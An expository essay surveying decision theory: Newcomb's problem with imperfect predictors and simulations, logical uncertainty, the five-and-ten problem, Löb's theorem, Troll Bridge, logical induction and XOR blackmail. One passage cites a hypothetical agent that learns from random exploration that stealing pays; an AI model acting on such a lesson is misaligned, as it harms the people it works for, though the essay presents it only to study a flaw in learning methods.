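| | Share of people | Share who take one box | Chance of a full box | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
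|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller category | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31.1% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

The case is still a Newcomb problem if a participant knows this whole table but not her own category. She might well not know her category if it depends on brain volume or a gene. If she takes one box, she has a 73% chance of being in the smaller category, compared with about 11% if she takes both. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing. If she learned her category, her choice would give her no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes whichever category she was in.

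She can also know her category, as long as she doesn't know how people in it tend to choose. Her own choice is then a small sample of their behaviour. Neal shows that the predictor's general accuracy applies exactly to her if nothing she believes distinguishes one category from another. But if the predictor is 70% accurate overall and she knows that her category contains only 20% of people, she should think it about 63% likely to be right about her.

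Strong opinions about how people in each category choose can move the figures much further. In Neal's most lopsided example, one participant should think the forecast 76.9% likely to be right if she takes one box but only 28.7% likely if she takes both. This clearly fails his condition, but EDT still favours taking one box by $55,000, because the opaque box has a 76.9% chance of being full if she takes one box and a 71.3% chance if she takes both. The condition is stricter than necessary for EDT and CDT to disagree, since they disagree whenever the two chances of a correct forecast add up to more than 100.1%.

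### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal thinks that participants in these feasible cases should take both boxes. The forecast and the choice are correlated because they have common causes, and the participant is uncertain what these are. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or restaurant bills. If a participant knew which influences linked her choice to the forecast, he thinks she would clearly do best to take both boxes, just as a smoker who knew whether she had the lesion would do best to smoke. Since this is true whatever the influences are, he concludes that it is also true when she doesn't know them.

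He supports this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. Participants know, say, that 80% of people choose the same way, but not which way. If the majority take one box, the predictor fills every opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Someone who thinks she is typical will treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority does, so EDT gives one-boxing an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But every opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and nobody there can argue for taking one box on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

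In the two-category case, one-boxers end up richer on average only because most of them belong to the category with the full boxes. Within each category, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. This is the clearest reply a two-boxer can give to the argument from wealth.

Ahmed rejects the step from "best whatever she might learn" to "best now". As Neal quotes him, an agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, because once she has it, she no longer takes her act as a sign of what is in the box. It can therefore be rational to take one box before and both after. This position is consistent. But suppose that, after the predictor has filled the boxes, a participant in the two-category case happens to get a free chance to learn her category, and that accepting reveals nothing about which category she is in. If she looks, she will take both boxes and can expect about $312,000.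 If she doesn't look and takes one box, her expected winnings according to EDT are $770,000. EDT therefore recommends that she not look, although looking can't change what is in the box.

### When the agent might be the simulation

Sorting people into categories is unlikely to make a predictor 99.99% accurate. Someone's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes back to her, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal thinks a predictor could foresee such things only by measuring her brain and running a detailed simulation of her thoughts before it fills the boxes. He also assumes that the simulation would be conscious, with experiences just like hers. A participant who knew all this couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, even if she knew her inclinations, her preferences and her decision theory.

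It matters because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation and that she is the real participant. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000. If she is real, it loses $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is then:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

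Neal gives this calculation, as does *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if she gives more than a 1 in 1,001 chance to being the simulation. But if, as the simulation, she wouldn't care what the real participant receives, she should choose as if she were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure that she isn't the real participant.

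When the predictor is less accurate, it is harder to say how likely the agent is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is 75% accurate. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. On one view, facing the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin, so tails remains 50% likely. If the coin landed tails, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, so her overall chance of being the simulation is 1/4. On the rival view, she should give equal probability to each of the three possible agents, one after heads and two after tails, so the chance is 1/3. Philosophers have the same disagreement about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who may wake once or twice and can't remember any earlier waking. The disagreement doesn't affect the advice here, because CDT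 favours taking one box by about $249,000 on the first view and $333,000 on the second.

If the predictor runs several simulations, CDT may recommend randomising. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and goes with the majority. If the agent expected every version of herself to take one box, a single change of mind wouldn't alter the majority, so she would do better to take both. If she instead planned to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, she would have no reason to change her plan. That plan is worth eight cents more than always taking one box.

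Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They compare CDT's choices with the policy that looks best in advance by EDT's standard. If everything that depends on the agent's policy responds smoothly to changes in it, they can always assign probabilities to her being each of those things so that CDT permits the best policy, though it may also permit worse ones. The method can fail if the dependence jumps, as with Nozick's predictor, who leaves the box empty if the agent randomises at all. They prove that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about who she is would make CDT permit the best policy.

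They also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor ran no simulation, on the grounds that anything certain to act as she does counts as a copy of her. This is hard to accept for a predictor that uses categories such as church membership, because a participant has little reason to wonder whether she is an entry in a table.

One objection is that uncertainty about being the simulation changes the problem. In the standard story, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. An agent who might be the simulation doesn't know this, because if she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't yet filled the real box. Neal accepts that this could violate his requirement that participants know the set-up. In that case, he says, no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible. Telling the agent that she is real wouldn't restore the original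 problem, since an accurate simulation would hear the same assurance and believe it. She would need a clue that the simulation lacked, but then the predictor would have simulated someone with different evidence, whose choice might differ from hers.

If the simulation case counts as a Newcomb problem, it can't be used to decide between EDT and CDT, because both recommend taking one box. Neal thinks it still weakens the case for EDT, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing is strongest when the predictor is almost never wrong, and CDT can explain the intuition in that situation. That explanation works only for people who suspect they might be simulated. It doesn't explain why many people would also take one box when they believe that the predictor is 90% accurate and has merely studied people like them.

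## When an algorithm cannot yet compute its own output

A predictor can know something that an agent doesn't, even when both have the same data, because the predictor may have finished a calculation that the agent hasn't. The agent then faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what it already knows. An agent can be uncertain about its own choice in this way, even if it has its complete source code.

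### Knowing the code but not the act

Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that knows its source code and its inputs. Its act follows from these facts, just as 7,336 follows from 6,288 + 1,048. Under probability theory, an agent must assign probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it is certain of. An agent that obeyed the theory perfectly would therefore know its act before choosing, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*.

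*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding logical omniscience is. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A bounded agent with no quick way to find the digit should instead give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7. The agent might similarly think it is 60% likely to take one box, while running the program that determines its choice.

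Perfect logical knowledge can also lead to contradiction. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure payoff on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will pick the sure payoff, it knows the gamble is worth 1, so it should gamble. If it knows it will gamble, it knows the gamble is worth 0, so it should take the sure payoff. So no agent can know what both options are worth and always choose the better one.

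In this argument, the gamble's value depends on what the agent will actually do, as it would under CDT. An EDT agent would value the gamble at 0, its payoff if taken, and choose the sure payoff. But if the agent knew it would do so, gambling would have probability zero, and EDT would again require dividing by zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing one's own action can cause trouble even without a predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In the *Embedded Agency* version, the agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world. The world pays out the value of the bill the agent takes.

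The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets y dollars". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten when the search ends. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

The trouble starts because formal logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. For an agent that takes the five, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is vacuously true.

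The argument also needs Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement S is true whenever the system has a proof of S, then the system can prove S. A consistent system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can also prove the statement. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to do so for any statement, even a false one.

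The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both L and that L has a proof. S follows from these, so the system has a proof of S, which by assumption means that S is true. So if L has a proof, then S is true. This is L itself, so L has a proof, and S follows.

In the five-and-ten problem, let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". The agent can reason as follows:

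1. Suppose S has a proof that the search will reach.
2. The agent will then take the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It won't take the ten, so the second half is vacuously true.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

The agent eventually finds this proof and takes the five. A limit on the length of proofs doesn't necessarily prevent this, since Löb's theorem has a version for reasoners with limited time and memory, which Critch (2016) gives in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. (Critch puts the theorem to better use, showing that programs able to write proofs about each other can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.)

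Every step in the agent's reasoning is valid, and S is true, but the agent mistakenly treats a vacuous conditional as information about what would happen if it took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Vladimir Slepnev's post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an early example, in which a malicious program feeds the agent a valid proof of this kind. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

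The agent could instead search for proofs from shortest to longest and compare the bills using the first one it finds. It would then take the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But if the world's code paid out the same amounts but were harder to analyse, the spurious proof could be shorter.

People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this belief does no harm because she still takes the $10. The program's absurd belief is about the $10, the better option, so the program takes the $5, which keeps the belief true.

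### Keeping the agent from knowing its act

Allowing for hardware failure, so that no agent is certain of its act, is a poor remedy because EDT's conditional probabilities then describe acts performed by mistake, as with the two-boxer who fumbles. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that goes left solely because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits and made it insane. A little uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof about the case where it does.

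The "chicken rule" is a more deliberate remedy. If the agent ever proves that it won't perform some act, it immediately performs that act. Such a proof would make its logic inconsistent, so an agent with consistent logic never finds one. Without this self-knowledge, it can't conclude that taking the ten yields nothing merely because it won't take the ten. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that it will never act on the rule.

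Random exploration gives the agent experience of every act, but it works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise the agent could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even then, an act may have different results when the agent does it unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unforeseen or unpunished, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing is profitable, even though it wouldn't get the job if it had a settled policy of stealing.

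Another approach is to give the agent reasonable probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with logical induction, which treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The agent is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who uses a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

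This one condition has many consequences. If a fast algorithm generates a series of provable statements, the agent learns to believe them well before it could prove them one by one. It also learns its own current probabilities, with an error that shrinks to zero.

A logical inductor can have that kind of self-knowledge without contradiction because it stays slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. Suppose someone with a brain scanner asks the agent how likely this claim is: "at 10am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". If the agent grows confident that the claim is true, the claim becomes false, and if it grows confident that the claim is false, the claim becomes true. A logical inductor that meets many such claims learns to assign them probabilities so close to 80% that it can't quite tell whether its own probability is above or below that number.

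However, an agent with reasonable probabilities about logic can still make unreasonable choices. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out why an agent can't simply maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities. In the five-and-ten problem, a wealthy trader could keep betting that the agent would get nothing if it took the ten. A conditional bet is void if its condition is false, so as long as the agent takes the five, the trader never loses money and the market price is never corrected. Demski's hunted robots had the same problem because experience couldn't correct their expectations about acts that no robot performed. The market would get some evidence if the agent sometimes chose at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require randomising.

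Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a way of making decisions, and that it is unclear whether it gives good beliefs about logically impossible suppositions. Their longer account, *Logical Induction* (2016), calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how these remedies can cause a bad decision. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent gets +10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for staying off the bridge.

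In the simplest version, the agent picks the act with the best payoff it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It must also have proved that crossing yields something better, so its logic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge, giving the agent −10. So if the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross.

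Staying off the bridge is understandable for an agent that relies only on proof, because it can't prove that its logic is consistent. It is harder to defend for an agent that weighs probabilities. Such an agent uses EDT and a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

Suppose the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of crossing for that reason. The expected value of crossing is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But if the agent had a proof that crossing yields −10, only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So by Löb's theorem, as before, the agent becomes certain that crossing yields −10, however small it had thought the risk was. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion left it only a millionth of a unit worse off.

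Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll counts it as a dumb reason to cross. *Troll Bridge* also describes a learning agent that uses logical induction. This agent may cross many times and get +10 each time, then notice the argument and never cross again. Demski leaves out the proof for this version, so the result is less secure than the others.

An agent that learns only from rewards might never learn to cross if the troll punishes exploration, but if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it will cross every time. The agents that reason logically refuse to cross, whatever they believed at the start.

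Demski has come to think of this as "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistent logic, like the lesion, is a hidden defect that makes an act more likely and also causes harm. The agent avoids the act because it would be a sign of the defect. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the agent would need to know that its logic is consistent and can't prove this by examining its own code.

A commenter on the post thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that acts only on proof would cross only if it had proved itself consistent, and any system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Demski replied that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move because she assumes that making it would mean she is a bad player, who would also play badly afterwards. The commenter's defence is reasonable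 for an agent that relies on proof, but it doesn't explain why an agent that can accept a 1% risk should treat disaster as certain.

CDT can avoid the trap if its estimate of what crossing would cause doesn't have to follow from what the agent can prove about crossing. But in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, whenever its estimate of what an act would cause differs from its expectation conditional on the act. He suggests that the two should agree in real situations, but neither should be calculated from the other. The agent could then expect +10 from crossing on both measures, and a hypothetical proof of disaster wouldn't stop it from crossing, which would block the argument from Löb's theorem. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that worked this way.

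### Learning without imagining the other act

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory applies to an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns only from the rewards it actually receives. The theory avoids asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which specifies an option to choose and the reward to expect from it. The agent also estimates for itself the reward it will get.

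The rationality criterion has two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards fall short of promises in those tests grows without limit.

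Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly with a perfect predictor, who also foresees the agent's tests. One hypothesis recommends taking one box and promises $1,000,000. Every test yields that amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must expect at least $1,000,000. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which requires taking one box nearly always. A rival hypothesis recommends taking both boxes and promises $1,001,000, but each test yields only $1,000. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in cases like this.

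In the gamble described earlier, the agent learns to take the sure 1/2. It can also handle bets on distant digits of π. Given a choice between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays 1 if a certain binary digit is 1 and nothing otherwise, the agent learns to prefer the 0.6, as long as it cannot predict such digits better than chance.

These results show that an agent can learn to choose well without working out its output in advance. But they hold only in the long run, so the theory doesn't determine what an agent should do the first time it sees two boxes, as in the standard Newcomb problem. An agent that meets the criterion for all hypotheses within some limit on computing time must also slightly exceed that limit itself.

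### Newcomb's problem with unequal computing power

EDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem can depend on whether the agent or the predictor finishes calculating first. Suppose both know the agent's code. If the agent can't work out its own output or the prediction, but thinks the predictor is 99% accurate, its choice is still evidence about what is in the opaque box. If it can compute the prediction before choosing, its choice provides no further evidence about the box.

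| What the agent has worked out | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent that can compute the prediction takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. Even a weak predictor can work this out without running the agent's whole program, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent's extra computing power costs it nearly a million dollars. Hoang's theorems gave a similar result for an agent with all the predictor's data, but here the agent and the predictor differ only in how much they can compute.

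The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* makes the contrast precise with two systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard system for whole numbers, and ZFC is the standard system for set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that whatever PA proves about whole numbers is true. In both cases, the agent looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act yields $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the act named in the first proof it finds.

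In one case, the predictor can search through all the proofs in PA, while the agent can search only ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent can't follow the predictor's whole search, but it can quickly prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box only if it finds such a proof, so the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent can't prove that either act yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

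In the other case, the systems are swapped. The predictor uses ZFC with a limited search, and the agent can search all of PA, so the agent can reproduce the predictor's calculation step by step. If the prediction were "one box", the agent would prove that taking both yields $1,001,000, and if it were "both", that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both either way, and the predictor can prove this, so the opaque box is empty.

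A commenter suggested that two-boxing might be right in the second case, because the agent's system doesn't know that the predictor's system is consistent, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing instead of proving that it yields $1,000,000. An agent whose code made it take one box would have received the $1,000,000.

A predictor that knows no more than the agent can also mislead an agent that learns by exploring. Suppose the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the agent's probability of taking one box, and the agent explores 1% of the time. While the agent usually takes one box, one-boxing earns an average of $990,000, but its random two-boxing earns $991,000, because the predictor can't tell when it will explore. The agent learns to take both boxes. After it switches, two-boxing earns an average of $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000,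 so exploring gives it no reason to switch back. Because the predictor can't foresee exploration, taking one box doesn't guarantee the million, and the theory in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to one-box.

If an EDT agent could choose whether to compute the prediction while still uncertain, it would choose not to, just as Neal's participants would, under EDT, avoid learning their category. Updateless decision theory (UDT) deals with this by having the agent follow whatever policy its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant object that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A bounded agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, so it never had an early viewpoint from which it could compare all its policies. They list combining UDT with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

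### The output as a variable

FDT handles the agent's uncertainty about its own output differently, by making that output the thing the agent chooses. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) explains the idea for timeless decision theory, a similar, earlier theory of Yudkowsky's.

Altair imagines two calculators, one built by Mayan engineers and the other in Song Dynasty China, both multiplying 758,439 by 990,452. Before anyone has seen either result, an observer who doesn't know the answer thinks its third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If she then sees an odd third digit on one calculator, she should be practically certain that the other calculator's is odd too.

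A causal diagram with one node for each machine doesn't give this result, because neither calculator influences the other. Adding their physical construction doesn't help, because once the observer knows exactly how both machines work, the diagram treats their outputs as independent, even though she still doesn't know the product. The solution, which Altair credits to Yudkowsky, is to add a logical node for the unknown answer to the multiplication, with an arrow to each calculator's output.

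The agent then does the same with its own decision procedure, adding a node for the procedure's output with arrows to the agent's act and to anything that runs or predicts the procedure. It evaluates each possible output by setting this node and ignoring whatever might have caused it, much as CDT does with the act. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely to be full. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT.

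A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input. If that output is "one box", supposing that it is "both boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,000. The true sum is 7,336, so the supposition implies that 336 = 0, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. FDT needs a way to suppose a different output while keeping the rest of arithmetic unchanged, except where the change should affect a prediction or copy of the procedure. Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals.

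Logical uncertainty gives an FDT agent probabilities for its possible outputs, but those probabilities don't identify which logical connections to keep when evaluating each output. Before the agent finishes calculating, it can give both outputs a positive probability and consider what each would be evidence of, but it is supposed to ignore some of that evidence. In *Troll Bridge*, the agent's output is evidence that its logic is inconsistent, and an FDT agent presumably shouldn't evaluate its acts as if its output could cause that inconsistency.

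It is also unclear where to put the arrows. Altair notes that no algorithm yet places them or supplies their probabilities. An exact copy of the agent clearly shares its output, but the case is less clear for a program that gives the same answers by a different method, or for a predictor that uses a rough model of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent's control over similar agents should decrease as the logical correlation between them weakens, but ask how this would work.

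Suppose the predictor is weak enough that the agent can simulate it. If FDT's diagram has an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction, FDT recommends one box, even though the agent could compute the prediction first. The predictor can then prove that the agent will take one box, and it fills the box. But if the agent treats the prediction as the fixed result of a separate calculation, it will take both boxes. FDT requires the agent to set the output of its decision procedure, but doesn't specify which way to draw the diagram.

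Supposing that an agent chooses differently seems easy to someone writing a decision problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the writer describes the payoff as a function of the agent, so she can replace the agent with one that makes another choice. An agent inside the problem can't observe that function. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of how to reason from such suppositions.

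*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when an agent would keep its present way of deciding instead of changing it. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. The paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a simple learning agent they built using infra-Bayesianism, a theory that allows for uncertainty the agent can't assign probabilities to. The agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed result across the possibilities it considers, and it chose the optimal strategy in tests on Newcomb's problem. Because it evaluates whole policies in an environment whose rewards may depend on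 its policy, it doesn't need to suppose that its code outputs something impossible. But its designers gave it a model of the kind of environment it was in. An agent without such a model would still have to work out which parts of the world depend on its output.

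## What a blackmail letter tells an agent about itself

An agent that can't work out its own output may still get evidence about it from someone who can. In the XOR blackmail problem, this evidence arrives by post. The predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites and has forecast whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving his letter. If he never errs, her disposition and the state of the house together settle whether she hears from him:

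| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

*XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) considers an agent who thinks termites are 10% likely and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pay. Suppose the predictor can foresee the toss. Beforehand, there is a 5% chance that she has termites and will refuse, and a 45% chance that she has none and will pay. The letter arrives only in these two cases, so once she has it, the chance of termites is 5/50, which is still 10%. But the chance that she will pay has risen from 50% to 90%, even though she hasn't tossed the coin yet.

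### What each theory recommends

Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she has them. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and recommends paying. This holds whatever she believed beforehand about the house or herself, as long as she gave each possibility a nonzero probability.

CDT uses a single probability of termites, p, for both acts. Paying is worth −$1,000 − p × $1,000,000 and refusing is worth −p × $1,000,000, so CDT recommends refusing, which is worth $1,000 more.

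FDT also recommends refusing, but by a different calculation. Her output affects whether the letter comes, so FDT evaluates each output across the whole table. With a 10% chance of termites, the expected losses are:

Pay: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

Refuse: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $100,000

Suppose an agent who refuses to pay gets the letter, finds termites, and wonders what would have happened if she had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if she follows CDT, she will think she would still have received the letter and had termites, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. If she follows FDT, she will think no letter would have come.

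Isaacs and Levinstein think the case supports David Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because the agent gets only good news for the $1,000. They prefer their own example, which replaces the predictor with self-knowledge. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red 90% of the time after tails and green 90% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he now sees red.

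If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he does pay, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. If he weights each possible red flash by its probability, his chance of torture is about 87%. EDT therefore recommends paying if he dreads torture enough, even though paying can't affect the coin. This recommendation depends on his knowing that he makes the same choice in both rounds. If he thought the two choices were independent, paying now would be no evidence that he had rigged the light before. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the argument also depends on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is.

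### Known payers and known refusers

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Eells's tickle defence doesn't help EDT with the letter, because the agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Eells was concerned with acts and states that have a common cause, as smoking and cancer do in the lesion story. Paying and termites instead have a common *effect*, the letter, and are unrelated until she learns that it has come. Similarly, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who finds the lawn wet and hears that it didn't rain can infer that the sprinkler was on. The agent therefore has no hidden cause of termites to detect by introspection.

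Still, whether self-knowledge helps depends on whether the predictor foresees her act or only reads her disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that he is never wrong about the act. Suppose instead that he reads her disposition perfectly, but 1% of the time she acts against it at random, which he can't foresee. If she began with no idea of her disposition, then after she receives the letter, her chance of termites is about 0.1% if she pays and 92% if she refuses. Paying has an expected cost of about $2,100 and refusing about $917,000, so EDT still recommends paying.

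Suppose she knows for certain whether she is disposed to pay or refuse. If she is a refuser, the letter means that she has termites, and paying by mistake wouldn't change that. She loses $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,001,000 if she pays. If she is a payer, the letter means that she has no termites, so she loses $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing. EDT recommends refusing in both cases, so a payer who learns her disposition has a reason to change it, while a refuser does not. In this respect refusal is like a ratifiable act, which still looks best to an agent who expects to perform it.

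She must be almost certain whether she is a payer or a refuser before EDT stops recommending payment. With these figures, she must have put the chance of being a payer below about one in 890,000, or the chance of being a refuser below about one in 11,000, before the letter came. The smoker in the earlier example needed to be only about 90% sure of her craving. The blackmail case requires more certainty because a refuser pays only by a rare slip, which makes paying strong evidence of being a payer, and because the stakes are a thousand times the price.

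The result reverses if the predictor foresees slips as well. A refuser who paid by mistake would then have received the letter only because he saw the mistake coming and her house was sound. EDT tells her to pay, even though she knows she is a refuser. A known payer should pay too, since refusing by mistake would mean termites. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this version, and a predictor needs surprisingly little foresight to produce part of the effect:

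| Share of slips the predictor foresees | EDT's advice to a known refuser | EDT's advice to a known payer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse, by $1,000 | Refuse, by $1,000 |
| One in 1,000 | Pay, by about $7,900 | Refuse, by about $890 |
| All | Pay, by $999,000 | Pay, by $999,000 |

In the middle row, an EDT agent that knows its own disposition, whether to refuse or to pay, prefers to do the opposite. With a 10% chance of termites, refusal is stable only if the blackmailer foresees fewer than about one slip in 9,000, and payment is stable only if he foresees more than about one in 112. CDT favors refusing by $1,000 in every cell, so a CDT agent can know its disposition without wanting to change it.

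Yudkowsky and Soares think the only way to stop an EDT follower from paying is to make her certain that she won't pay, which leaves her unable to evaluate paying. They agree with Joyce that a theory that needs this kind of help can't be the correct one. The table gives EDT a slightly better defence, but it works only if the predictor doesn't account for slips.

### Threats that should not have come

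In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this case blackmail because it isn't what people normally mean by the word. Payment buys something in ordinary blackmail, but this sender didn't put the termites there, and paying him won't remove them.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both him and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. He has a program that will publish it unless she sends $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running even he can't stop it. Since he would lose money too, he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. An agent who follows EDT or CDT pays once she receives the threat, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he threatens her.

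FDT recommends refusing, since the blackmailer doesn't threaten people he predicts will refuse. It still recommends refusing if he wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, because refusing then costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it recommends paying.

An agent who believes she would refuse to pay blackmail may still receive a threat. The blackmailer may have made a mistake, or she may not be the agent she took herself to be. The threat is therefore evidence about her character, and it can outweigh a good deal of introspection. Suppose she was 99% sure that she would refuse, and the blackmailer threatens every payer but only 0.09% of refusers. After receiving the threat, she should be only about 8% sure that she will refuse. To still think she is more likely to refuse than pay, she would have to have been over 99.91% sure beforehand.

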